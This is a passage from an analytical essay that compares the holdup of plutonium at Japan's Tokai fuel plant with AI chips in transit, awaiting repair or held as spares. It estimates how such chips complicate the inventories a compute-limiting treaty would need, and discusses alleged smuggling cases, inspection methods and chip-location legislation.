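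Lyman questioned how the ministry could state these amounts to the kilogram, since plutonium in discarded tubes and liquid waste is hard to measure and the original isotopic mix of the fuel was uncertain. The remaining 59 kilograms are more than seven significant quantities, though less than 1 per cent of what the plant had handled. Some of that plutonium may never have existed, because the reactor calculations could have been too high. At the fuel plant, by contrast, the missing plutonium was mostly in the machines, where PNC could recover it.

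### Stuck plutonium in the 2004 accounts

Japan's published plutonium figures for the mid-1990s did not show changes inside each plant, so readers cannot tell from them how the clean-out affected the fuel plant's books. The government first added a chart of these changes to its figures for 2004. For the fuel plant, the chart combined several causes into one number, a decrease of 9 kilograms. JAEA supplied the breakdown at the request of Nobuto Hosaka, a member of parliament, and CNIC published it.

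| Change in the fuel plant's stock, 2004 | Kilograms of plutonium |
|---|---|
| MUF | +11.8 |
| Transferred to retained waste | −9.4 |
| Radioactive decay | −11.3 |
| Difference between the sender's and the plant's figures | −0.4 |
| Returned from retained waste | +0.05 |
| Total | −9.25 |

These figures reverse the usual sign of MUF, so a plus means that the stocktake found more plutonium than the books showed.

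Most of the extra 11.8 kilograms was the glove-box plutonium that Japan had agreed with the IAEA to measure and enter in the accounts. The operator then moved it into retained waste, a category for material that a plant still holds but does not expect to recover for the time being. The plutonium was thus recorded as a gain and removed from the ordinary inventory in the same year, which the total alone would not show.

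CNIC said that the MUF was less than one significant quantity, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium. That was true of the reprocessing plant, where the MUF was 1 kilogram, but the fuel plant's was 11.8 kilograms. CNIC may have meant the amount left after the transfer to waste, about 2.4 kilograms.

The 9.4 kilograms moved to waste are close to the "less than 10" that PNC said remained in 1996. Some of this may be the same plutonium, left out of the accounts for eight years until instruments could measure it well enough. But some could have built up after 1996, and CNIC does not say which equipment the plutonium came from.

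A correction like this can also hide a loss in the same year. If someone had removed 8 kilograms from the plant in 2004, the books would have shown a gain of 3.8 kilograms instead of 11.8, which would have given a reader no reason to worry. Inspectors could guard against this by measuring the old deposit separately and comparing it with the amount entered, and presumably they did. Nobody else can repeat that check from the published figures.

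The decay figure is also unusual. The plant had taken plutonium out of long storage to use as raw material, and that day it recorded all the decay since the last entry. Like the stuck powder, the decay had built up over years but appeared in the accounts all at once.

### The plant in Japan's latest report

At the end of 2025, Tokai's fuel fabrication facility held 3,907 kilograms of plutonium, according to *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), which Japan's Cabinet Office published on 5 August. That is almost 490 significant quantities. Of the total, 3,267 kilograms were in MOX powder and other material in stock or in process, and 640 were in finished fuel assemblies and similar items. The report does not specify how much of the first group is scrap.

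The stock hardly changed during the year, starting at 3,908 kilograms, losing 1.8 to radioactive decay and gaining 0.5 as MUF. According to the Cabinet Office's notes, MUF can come from measurement error or from plutonium that sticks to equipment. Officials had struggled to explain the second cause to the public in 1994. In June 2026 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Japan had remained in peaceful activities during 2025.

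Half a kilogram is a very small discrepancy in a stock of nearly 4 tonnes, but no plutonium entered the plant's fabrication process in 2024 or 2025. Powder that stays in sealed containers does not settle inside machines, and inspectors can check most of the stock by counting containers and examining seals. The figure therefore does not show whether the equipment installed after 1996 traps less powder than the old equipment did. In the same report, the reprocessing facilities, which also recovered no plutonium in 2025, show a MUF of −3.2 kilograms. Japan's remaining fuel-plant glove boxes are gradually going out of use. *Decommissioning of Pre-dismantling Temporary Waste Storage Facility 3* (Shinozaki, Aita and colleagues, 2022) describes the dismantling of one set of them in the plant itself.

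## AI chips in transit, awaiting repair and held as spares

An international agreement limiting the computing power that states may use to train AI would be hard to enforce without a count of each state's AI chips, because a state could run a forbidden project on chips unknown to inspectors. For this reason, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would give states 120 days to locate and inventory their large chip clusters, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international registry of chip production and sales.

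Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and a factory can give each one a serial number. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a registry that would follow every advanced chip from manufacture to destruction, and likens it to nuclear material accountancy. The narrower comparison with holdup is that plutonium stuck in a glove box and a chip on a warehouse shelf both still exist, but neither is where inspectors can most easily count it. This comparison does not come from these proposals, and only the arithmetic below supports it.

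Checking how chips are used would not find uninstalled ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which inspectors estimate all the computing an operator does, for instance by counting the hours its chips are active, and then check that declared work explains nearly all of it. An unplugged chip does no computing, so it adds nothing to the estimate or to the declared work.

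Uninstalled chips are those not running in a data centre. They may be in transit, awaiting repair or held as spares.

### From the factory to the data centre

Chips are easiest to count where they are made. The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them, according to *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. Probably only two or three plants run the process that most AI chips need.

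After that, a chip passes through several companies, each of which keeps its own records. The table shows a typical route, though large buyers may deal with Nvidia directly.

| Where the chip is | Who holds the record | What the record covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory and packaging plant | Manufacturer and chip designer | Wafers processed and working chips finished |
| Server assembler | Assembler | Which chips went into which server or rack |
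| Distributor or system integrator | Distributor or integrator | The next buyer and the invoice |
| Customs | Exporter, importer and customs authority | Type, quantity, value and declared destination |
| Warehouse | Carrier, warehouse company and buyer | Crates or racks received and released |
| Data centre | Operator | Serial numbers and positions of equipment |

Nvidia sells to direct customers, such as assemblers, distributors and cloud companies, and indirect customers buy through them. In its filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) assigns revenue to the country where the direct customer has its headquarters, and warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere. Customers based in Taiwan accounted for $27.0 billion of the quarter's $96.2 billion in revenue. Taiwan has large server assemblers, so many of those chips presumably went on to data centres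 in other countries. A government could not work out from these figures how many chips had entered its territory.

The registry proposals are meant to fill this gap. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes giving each chip a unique identifier and requiring producers, sellers and resellers to report every transfer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would instead require owners to register their chips and the chips' locations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would have inspectors check the registry against factory logs, customs and shipping papers, and purchase and deployment data.

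*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a census of existing chips, based on chipmakers' records and any government registries. Many chips would probably be listed at first under companies that had since sold them.

Registry counts can be wrong even if everyone reports honestly, because a chip's owner and location can change on different days. A buyer in one country may own a rack that is still in an assembler's warehouse in another. Unless the registry has a rule for such cases, both countries may count the rack, or neither may. The draft treaty would require at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, so inspectors would know that chips are about to move but not when they will start running.

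### What Nvidia's inventory shows

Chips that Nvidia has not yet sold appear in its accounts, but in dollars. On 26 July 2026, it held $31.6 billion of inventory:

| Nvidia's inventory, billions of dollars | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | 3.8 | 11.3 |
| Work in process | 8.8 | 13.4 |
| Finished goods | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| Total | 21.4 | 31.6 |

The total had been $10.1 billion in January 2025, according to *Consolidated Financial Statements*, a compilation from Nvidia's filings. It tripled in the next 18 months. Quarterly revenue also roughly doubled in the year to July 2026.

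These amounts cannot be converted into a number of chips, because they are stated at cost and also cover networking equipment and graphics cards for gaming. Work in process, meaning partly finished products, includes processors without their memory. These cannot yet run AI software, so a registry needs a rule for when to start counting a chip. Starting at the finished product would miss processors on their way to the packaging plant, while starting earlier would mean tracking units that later fail testing.

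A company can also write down chips that it still holds. In the first half of its 2027 financial year, Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge on the H200, an older chip for which demand had fallen. A year earlier it took a $4.5 billion charge on the H20. Both charges also covered orders that Nvidia had placed with suppliers, so they do not show how many chips existed. But an inspector who estimated unsold stock from its book value could overlook chips that Nvidia had written down.

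Export rules can also lengthen a chip's journey. The US government licensed Nvidia to sell small numbers of H200 chips to certain Chinese customers, on condition that the chips were first inspected in the United States. Nvidia shipped only a fraction of what the licenses allowed, partly because the Chinese government restricted the sales.

### Delivered chips without power

Some chips arrive months before their owners can run them. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack with 72 GPUs, draws up to 142 kilowatts and cannot run at a site without enough power or cooling.

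Amazon's cloud division expected to receive about $5 billion of these racks under a programme called Early Rack Receipt, followed by about $3 billion a month, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*, which relied on internal emails that Business Insider obtained. *What are dark GPUs* (Singh, 2026) dated the first $5 billion to August 2026. Some racks went to intermediate warehouses because certain Amazon sites lacked the power to run them. Amazon called it "best business practice" to keep finished hardware close to where it would be used, and said it had systems for tracking the equipment.

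The dollar amounts are for deliveries, so they do not show how many racks were in storage. IBTimes UK cautioned that the emails did not prove all the incoming racks were idle. If a rack costs $4 million, $5 billion buys 1,250 racks with 90,000 GPUs, and each further $3 billion adds 54,000 GPUs.

Nvidia had given investors a different impression in August, when it said on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that its hardware was "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". The company probably meant only hardware already installed, which would be compatible with racks in Amazon's warehouses. The statement is not evidence that every chip Nvidia has sold is running.

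Singh's term "dark GPUs" covers chips that a company has bought but cannot switch on or cannot fully use. It is broader than "uninstalled chips" because it includes chips running at half capacity in a working data centre, where inspectors can count them.

Construction delays could enlarge the stock of waiting chips. *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026) reported an estimate by the analysts Sightline Climate that 30 to 50 per cent of the American AI data centres planned for 2026 would be late or cancelled. At least 16 gigawatts of capacity was due by the end of the year, but only about 5 gigawatts was under construction. At 142 kilowatts a rack, one gigawatt would power about 7,000 racks, or 500,000 GPUs, before allowing for cooling. A gigawatt of delay need not leave that many chips waiting, since buyers can send racks to another site or postpone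 the order. Nvidia lists postponed orders among its business risks.

Even where the power is ready, installation takes weeks. Nvidia says the largest cloud companies brought its newest systems, Vera Rubin, into production in about one month, half the time the previous generation took (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). Nvidia has a commercial reason to quote its fastest customers, so the average is probably longer.

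### Chips awaiting repair

When a chip stops working, technicians can sometimes fix it in place by restarting it or replacing a cable. If that fails, they remove it and send it to a repair depot or back to the vendor. Several chips often share a board or tray, so one fault can take working chips out of service as well. For example, if technicians send away a four-chip tray because one chip is faulty, they also remove three working chips.

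The operator's maintenance system records a failed chip's removal, and the vendor's returns system records its arrival. In between, the carrier may know only that it has a parcel. The vendor then repairs the chip and returns it, sends a different one, or scraps it. A replacement has its own serial number, so a registry must link it to the failed chip. Otherwise one chip will seem to be missing and another will have no known origin. Some vendors may send the replacement before they receive the failed chip. The operator's total then never falls, and the vendor has an extra chip, which it may refurbish and send to another customer.

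A dishonest operator could easily claim that a missing chip had been scrapped. Under the draft treaty, broken, defective and surplus chips would continue to count as functional until an international body had certified their destruction. This closes the loophole, but it keeps scrapped chips in the inventory until they are certified. If a country scraps 10,000 chips a year and certification takes a year, its inventory will include about 10,000 scrapped chips at any time.

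Published failure rates vary with what counts as a failure. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on keeping AI services running when hardware breaks, cites IBM's experience that 2 to 5 per cent of the hardware in its AI clusters fails each month, and that many of these failures require repair by the vendor. Over a year, that adds up to 24 to 60 per cent. The figure covers hardware in general, possibly including cables and power supplies, so the chips themselves are probably sent away for repair much less often.

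*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, 2025) analysed two and a half years of GPU errors on Delta, a large American academic computer. The average time between errors was more than 30 times as long for the memory as for the rest of the GPU hardware. The most fragile part was a small control processor on the GPU. These results are useful for predicting interruptions, but they don't show how many chips were sent for repair, because some errors may need only a restart.

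According to its accounts, Nvidia used $401 million of its provision for returns and warranty claims in the quarter to July 2026, up from $156 million a year earlier. That is about 2.6 times as much, while revenue roughly doubled. One faulty product line could explain why the amount grew faster than revenue, and so could the age of the equipment, since claims follow sales with a delay. The higher spending on claims still suggests that more hardware is moving between customers and repairers.

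### Spares

Operators keep spares because a single failure can interrupt a job that uses thousands of chips. *ReviveMoE* cites an extreme case in which dealing with failures took up 56 per cent of the time Meta spent training one large language model.

Spare chips may be kept at the data centre, in a depot that serves several sites, or with the vendor. The data centre's staff record the spares on site, and a depot has its own stock system. Spares at the vendor are the hardest for outsiders to identify, because they may be in the same inventory as chips for sale. If a vendor reserves 500 chips for a customer under a service contract, both companies might report them, or neither might because each expects the other to.

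Some operators also keep extra servers switched on to take over from any that fail. These "hot" spares are in running racks, so they count as installed. Cui simulated larger systems and estimated that operators would need 5 to 20 per cent more GPU capacity than the work required to absorb failures. If each GPU server were available 99.9 per cent of the time, the requirement would fall to roughly 1 to 5 per cent. The estimate does not separate hot spares from chips on a shelf, and an operator with many hot spares needs fewer on the shelf.

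When a chip fails, a spare replaces it in the rack and the failed chip goes for repair, so there is one fewer spare and one more chip in repair. Once repaired, the chip becomes a spare. The number of running chips stays the same throughout, and so does the total of spares and chips in repair, as long as nobody scraps a chip.

### Flow multiplied by waiting time

The number of chips in transit or in repair depends on how many enter each day and how long they stay:

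chips in the pool = chips entering per day × average days they stay

If 1,000 chips a day enter a warehouse and each stays 30 days, the warehouse holds the last 30 days' arrivals, or 30,000 chips. This calculation, daily arrivals times average stay, is known in queueing theory as Little's law. It holds for any steady flow, even if some chips move through much faster than others.

A hypothetical country has 1,000,000 installed chips and receives another 600,000 a year. Each new chip spends 45 days in transit. Each year 5 per cent of installed chips fail and take 60 days to repair, and operators hold spares equal to 2 per cent of the fleet.

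| Pool | Calculation | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| In transit | 600,000 × 45 ÷ 365 | 74,000 |
| Awaiting repair | 1,000,000 × 5% × 60 ÷ 365 | 8,200 |
| Spares | 1,000,000 × 2% | 20,000 |
| Total | | 102,000 |

About 9 per cent of the country's chips are therefore not running in any data centre, although nobody has stolen or hidden one. For comparison, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found listings that implied a stock of around 100,000 smuggled H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, in December 2024. It called the data patchy and likely unreliable. A medium-sized fleet can have as many chips as that in transit, awaiting repair or held as spares.

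The result is sensitive to the assumptions. Each row of the next table changes only one of them. The rows on failures assume that every failed chip spends 60 days in repair.

| Changed assumption | Uninstalled chips |
|---|---|
| None | 102,000 |
| 30 days in transit | 78,000 |
| 90 days in transit | 176,000 |
| 2% of chips fail each month | 133,000 |
| 5% of chips fail each month | 193,000 |
| Spares equal to 5% of the fleet | 132,000 |
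| Spares equal to 20% of the fleet | 282,000 |

The rows with the highest failure rate and the most spares are probably unrealistic, because they count all of IBM's hardware failures as chips sent away for repair and all of Cui's extra capacity as chips on a shelf. The transit time matters more, because it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

A rough check on the 45-day figure is to divide Nvidia's inventory of finished goods by its daily cost of sales, which gives the average wait before sale. At a gross margin of 75 per cent, the $96.2 billion of sales in the July quarter cost Nvidia about $24.1 billion, so its $6.9 billion of finished goods was about 26 days' worth. Adding the month that the fastest cloud companies need for installation makes 56 days, before any time at an assembler, at sea or in customs. So 45 days is probably too short if the count starts when Nvidia finishes a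 chip, but more plausible if it starts when the chip enters the country.

The 45 days are also an average, and a few slow deliveries can raise it a lot. Suppose that nine chips in ten take 30 days and the tenth waits 180 days for power. The average is still 45 days and 74,000 chips are still in transit, but about 30,000 of them, or 40 per cent, belong to the slow tenth. Similarly, three of Tokai's 17 glove boxes held more than half of the stuck plutonium.

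Counting chips also understates the computing power involved, because the chips in transit are mostly the newest. If each is three times as powerful as the average installed chip, the 102,000 uninstalled chips have about 20 per cent of the country's computing power, compared with 9 per cent of its chips. An agreement that limits computing power would have to weight each chip by how powerful it is.

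The invented country's GPU supply is not especially large. At $4 million a rack, Amazon's $3 billion a month would buy almost 650,000 GPUs a year, more than the country receives. If half of them waited two months for power, Amazon alone would have 54,000 in storage at any time.

### When deliveries double

Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose by 117 per cent in the year to July 2026 and by 110 per cent in the year to October, according to Tom's Hardware. Newer products cost more, so revenue doesn't exactly track the number of chips sold, but a country's deliveries could plausibly double in a year.

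Suppose the invented country's deliveries jump from 600,000 a year to 1,200,000 on 1 January, and transit still takes 45 days. Suppliers ship 1,200,000 chips during the year. For the first 45 days, the chips that start running are those shipped at the old rate, about 74,000 of them. Over the other 320 days, about 1,052,000 start running at the new rate:

1,200,000 − (74,000 + 1,052,000) = 74,000

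An inspector who compared the year's shipments with the chips switched on would find 74,000 fewer switched on than shipped. All of the missing chips are in transit, where the total has risen from 74,000 to 148,000. At Tokai, too, only the change in holdup entered the balance, so growing holdup produced a gap every year even though no plutonium was missing.

If deliveries stay at 1,200,000 the following year, the number in transit stays at 148,000 and the gap is zero. If they double again, the gap that year is 148,000. Slower growth leaves a smaller gap each year. If deliveries fall back to 600,000, the chips already on the way keep arriving, so 74,000 more start running that year than suppliers ship. Stuck powder, by contrast, stays in the machines until someone cleans it out.

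The larger fleet also needs more spares and repairs. If the country retires no chips, it has about 2.1 million installed by the end of the first year. At the same rates, chips in repair or held as spares rise from 28,000 to about 60,000.

A power shortage can produce the same gap even if deliveries stay at 600,000 a year. If the average time in transit rises from 45 to 90 days, the number in transit again grows by 74,000. The total alone would not show whether the chips were late or someone had taken them. At the doubled rate of 1.2 million a year, about 3,300 chips arrive each day, so hiding 10,000 would look the same as an average delay of three more days.

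## Closing a chip balance when many chips are not installed

At Tokai, PNC and the IAEA measured the stuck plutonium in place, and PNC then cleaned it out and redesigned the equipment. Inspectors could take the same steps with uninstalled chips. Estimating the number of chips would fail for the same reason that measuring in place failed at Tokai, but the equivalent of the clean-out is easy because each chip is a separate object with its own number.

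### Estimating the number from averages

The invented country has 1,000,000 installed chips and about 102,000 uninstalled ones. An inspector can calculate the second figure from the records by taking every chip that ever entered the country and subtracting those exported, scrapped or installed. Multiplying daily arrivals by average waiting times gives a separate estimate, as the neutron detectors did at Tokai.

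If the books show 102,000 uninstalled chips but someone has taken 10,000, the averages should give an estimate of about 92,000. With a standard error of 15 per cent, or about 15,000 chips, the smallest loss inspectors would reliably detect under the 3.29 rule used for the glove boxes is about 50,000 chips, about half the total. They would notice a loss of 10,000 about one time in six.

To detect 10,000 missing chips reliably, inspectors would need an estimate accurate to about 3 per cent, or 3,000 chips. The country receives about 1,600 chips a day, so they would have to know the average transit time to within two days, even if they knew exactly how many chips were spares or under repair. Customs, freight and power connections all affect that average. Inspectors could hardly know it that precisely without tracking individual shipments, which would make the estimate unnecessary.

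### Listing every chip and checking a sample

The chip version of a clean-out is a list of all 102,000 serial numbers with the location of each, which inspectors test by looking for a random sample. Suppose 10,000 of the listed chips are not there. The chance that one randomly chosen chip is present is then 92,000 ÷ 102,000, or about 0.90. The chance that all of n chosen chips are present is roughly 0.90 multiplied by itself n times, which falls below 5 per cent when n reaches 30:

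(92,000 ÷ 102,000)³⁰ ≈ 0.045

Thirty checks would reveal the loss 95 times out of 100. Finding a loss of 1,000 chips equally reliably would take about 300 checks, and a loss of 100 about 3,000. This method produces few false alarms, because a chip is either on its shelf or not. Some will still occur because clerks sometimes record the wrong shelf.

The list and the random sample expose different kinds of false reporting. If the owners leave the 10,000 stolen chips off the list, it falls short of the 102,000 in the books, and inspectors can identify the missing chips by serial number. If the owners include them, the list matches the books, but a random sample will probably contain one of the false entries.

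The Tokai clean-out, including the new glove boxes, cost about $100 million. Scanning 102,000 serial numbers at a minute each would take 1,700 hours, about a year's work for one person. Most owners already keep these numbers in their stock systems, and scanning them doesn't require anyone to stop a production line or dispose of contaminated scrap. The sampling works only if inspectors can visit any listed location and can tell a real chip from a fake.

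### Shorter queues and fewer depots

PNC's new glove boxes were supposed to leave less plutonium to measure. Chip owners could similarly leave fewer chips to count by shortening the time that chips wait. Cutting the average transit time from 45 to 30 days would reduce the invented country's uninstalled chips to 78,000. A 15 per cent error would still hide about 38,000 of them, so shorter queues help mainly by leaving fewer chips to list and visit. Operators could time deliveries to match their power supply, but a company that fears a shortage will want its chips early, as Amazon apparently did.

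Using fewer depots makes inspections harder to cheat. An owner can move chips between depots if the visits are days apart, and inspectors could visit 10 depots on the same morning but probably not 200.

If the sender and receiver both logged serial numbers at every handover, one named company would always be responsible for each chip, which would narrow the search when one goes missing. If a chip went missing while passing through four companies in 45 days, the loss could be traced to one company and a period of about 11 days.

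### Chips in transit

Every company has to list the chips it holds at the same moment, for instance midnight GMT on 31 December. If a carrier makes its list on 30 December and a data centre makes its own on 2 January, chips delivered in between appear on both. At 1,600 chips a day, that would be about 5,000 chips counted twice. If the data centre makes its list first, chips delivered in between appear on neither.

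Chips sent before the cut-off but not received by then count as in transit. Inspectors match each one to a later receipt and put any still unmatched after, say, 90 days on an overdue list. Many will be overdue for innocent reasons. If a tenth of deliveries wait 180 days for power, about 15,000 chips will be overdue at any time. Each should still have a warehouse address, so inspectors can sample this group more heavily.

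The simplest way to hide a diversion here is to report a shipment as delayed, lost or stolen. Inspectors should therefore keep a lost shipment in the balance as an open loss until someone finds it, even if an insurer has paid for it. They could also use the draft treaty's 14 days' notice of transfers to choose some shipments and meet them on arrival.

Matching records does not help if the receiver is part of the scheme. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, using false papers that named it as the final user. The manufacturer was Super Micro, which assembles servers containing Nvidia chips. Prosecutors allege that a logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them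 to China without the licence that US export rules require.

At least $510 million of servers allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At $4 million for a rack of 72 GPUs, that would be about 9,000 chips. The indictment does not name the chip model, and a cheaper model would mean more chips. A loss of 10,000 chips is therefore realistic for inspectors to look for, and the alleged shipments would have moved roughly that many in about three weeks.

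### The dummy servers

To satisfy auditors, the group allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas of the servers. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026) described them as empty shells, supposedly awaiting deployment to local customers. The alleged scheme relied on auditors not expecting uninstalled servers to be running.

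Surveillance cameras recorded people using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas. The Justice Department says the manufacturer audited one warehouse in August 2025, and that some of the same replicas were later displayed there for a US Commerce Department inspection. The group seems to have known about both visits in advance. Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, also reported an allegation that one auditor was away at entertainment paid for by the buyer, and received photos and videos of the replicas instead of inspecting them in person.

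Most of this remains unproven. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant. Its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and a third man has not appeared in court.

If the allegations are right, a serial-number list and a random sample would not have been enough, because an inspector who scanned the stickers would have found the expected numbers. Opening a few servers would have revealed empty shells. Better replicas might pass that inspection, so the safest check is to switch on a sampled server and read the identity stored in its chips' electronics. A warehouse can't supply the 142 kilowatts a full rack needs, but inspectors could run a single tray on a test bench. This is slower than scanning labels, but with only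 30 or so chips to check, the work would still be modest.

Other cases also involve false destinations or papers:

- Three people allegedly sought chips from a Californian company for shipment to China through Thailand, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*.
- Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* mentions a US indictment of November 2025 over a route through Thailand and Malaysia.
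- In August 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people who had allegedly helped to forge documents covering server exports to China, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), which quoted Ars Technica.
- In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, on its list of firms subject to export restrictions, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, recorded. Megaspeed faced allegations that it had helped to supply restricted chips to China.

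Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December that some of the company's chips had reached China, according to *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* in The Business Times.

These accounts concern chips in shipment or storage, and none mentions faked repairs or misused spares. This may be because shipments are easier to divert or because investigators examine them more closely. The methods described below for hiding chips in repair and among spares are therefore deductions from how the records work.

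### Chips awaiting repair

When technicians remove a faulty chip, the operator should open a case under its serial number. The case closes when the same chip comes back, when the vendor supplies the serial number of a replacement, or when an independent witness sees the chip destroyed. The invented country would open 50,000 cases a year and have about 8,200 open at a time.

An operator could report 10,000 working chips as failed and send them somewhere else. The country's reported annual failure rate would rise from 5 to 6 per cent, which would not stand out because published failure rates differ by much more than that. The vendor's receipts are a better test, because the 10,000 chips would have left the operator without reaching the vendor. If the vendor is involved too, inspectors have to look for the chips at the repair depot.

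Destruction is harder to verify. Someone could put a working chip's label on a dead one, crush the dead one in front of the witness, and keep the working chip. A chip in a stored server can be identified by switching it on, but this may not work for a dead chip. The witness would need a mark that is difficult to transfer, perhaps one that the factory engraves on the chip and photographs before shipping.

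Repair records can also expose fakes elsewhere. At a 5 per cent annual failure rate, about 500 of 10,000 running chips should fail each year. A buyer that claims to have installed 10,000 chips but never sends one back warrants a visit, unless it does its own repairs. Nvidia told Reuters that it gives no service or support to illegally diverted systems (Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, 2026, *US charges three tied to Super Micro Computer with helping smuggle billions*). If so, smuggled chips should seldom appear in its returns, and any that did would give investigators a serial number to trace.

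### Spares and chips shown twice

Spares are the easiest chips to control because they are supposed to stay where they are. The owner lists them and locks them in a cage or cabinet, and inspectors attach numbered seals that show if anyone has opened it. When staff need a spare, they break the seal and record the serial numbers of the spare and the failed chip it replaces. An ordinary swap leaves the combined number of spares and chips in repair unchanged, so if someone removes a spare and no failed chip takes its place, the balance shows a shortfall.

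An operator could run its spares on an undeclared project between inspections and put them back on the shelf before the next one. At the GB300 rack's rate of roughly 2 kilowatts a GPU, the 20,000 spares would need about 40 megawatts, so using them all would show up in electricity records, but using a few hundred would not. The main protection against this is unbroken seals, along with unpredictable visits.

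When a vendor holds spares for a customer, the service contract should state which company reports them.

An owner missing 1,000 chips could also hide the gap by showing inspectors another 1,000 at two sites, trucking them from one to the other between visits. If owners must submit complete lists of serial numbers before the first visit, inspectors can spot any number that appears twice. To avoid this, the owner would have to relabel the chips for the second site, and inspectors could expose the false labels by switching on a few of the chips. Inspectors can also seal the chips they have counted at the first site until they finish at the second. At the Southeast Asian warehouse, two different sets of inspectors were allegedly shown the same replicas, and they might have noticed if they had shared photographs and lists.

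### What location rules require

The main American proposal on chip location is the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In June a Michigan congressman offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips sent to, or transferred within, foreign countries. The mechanism would have to show whether a chip has gone illegally to a country such as China.

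The department could choose among several mechanisms, which would probably apply to uninstalled chips as follows.

| Mechanism | In transit | Awaiting repair | Spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic audit or inventory at the approved destination | Only after arrival | Only while still on site | Yes, if stored there |
| Periodic statement by a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for | Only if the company keeps control on the way | Yes, if it does or directly supervises the repair | Yes |
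| Location signal exchanged with a trusted server | No, the chip is off | No, unless someone switches it on | No, unless someone switches it on |

The department could also accept other methods that it considers reliable. The location signal is the most disputed method. An industry association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but a congressman said Nvidia had told him privately that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Even if Nvidia can meet them, a location signal gives no information about a chip that is still in its crate.

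Uninstalled chips could also trigger too many reports. The amendment would let the department require a report when a mechanism fails, after a reasonable time to check, to confirm that a chip is where it should be. If that covered every chip that did not answer a signal, the invented country could generate tens of thousands of reports about chips that were waiting for power. The department would need a separate status for uninstalled chips, with an address and an expected start date.

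The amendment would also allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user. The department could require anyone involved in making, selling or shipping the chips to supply this information. This is the part of the amendment closest to a registry, and it could include uninstalled chips. But the requirements could not apply to chips inside the United States, so the record would omit racks stored in American warehouses. An agreement that also limited American computing power would need a separate count of those racks.

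In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues that the record should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty, and that inspections should be random or at very short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the dummy servers support the case for unpredictable inspections. The bill calls for "periodic" audits, and people who know the date of an audit have time to prepare a warehouse.

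Congress had not settled the matter by early December 2026. Lau and colleagues reported that lawmakers were circulating revised versions of the Chip Security Act and other chip bills for inclusion in the defence bill. On 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted the head of an advocacy group who put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65 per cent. The Senate had already passed a separate bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines from successful cases, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Such payments could help especially with uninstalled chips, since warehouse staff may be the first to notice a fake server.

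Under a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). They also need one for any data centre that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries. The requirement applies when a chip is exported or transferred, so it may keep some chips out of a suspicious warehouse but does not provide a count of the chips inside.

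On 30 November Nvidia began requiring emerging cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as $6 billion would buy at the rack price above, or as Amazon expects to receive in two months. It works only on servers that are switched on. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, which could cover uninstalled chips, but that it has not published the inspection procedures or the penalties for failing.

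### Where chips differ from plutonium

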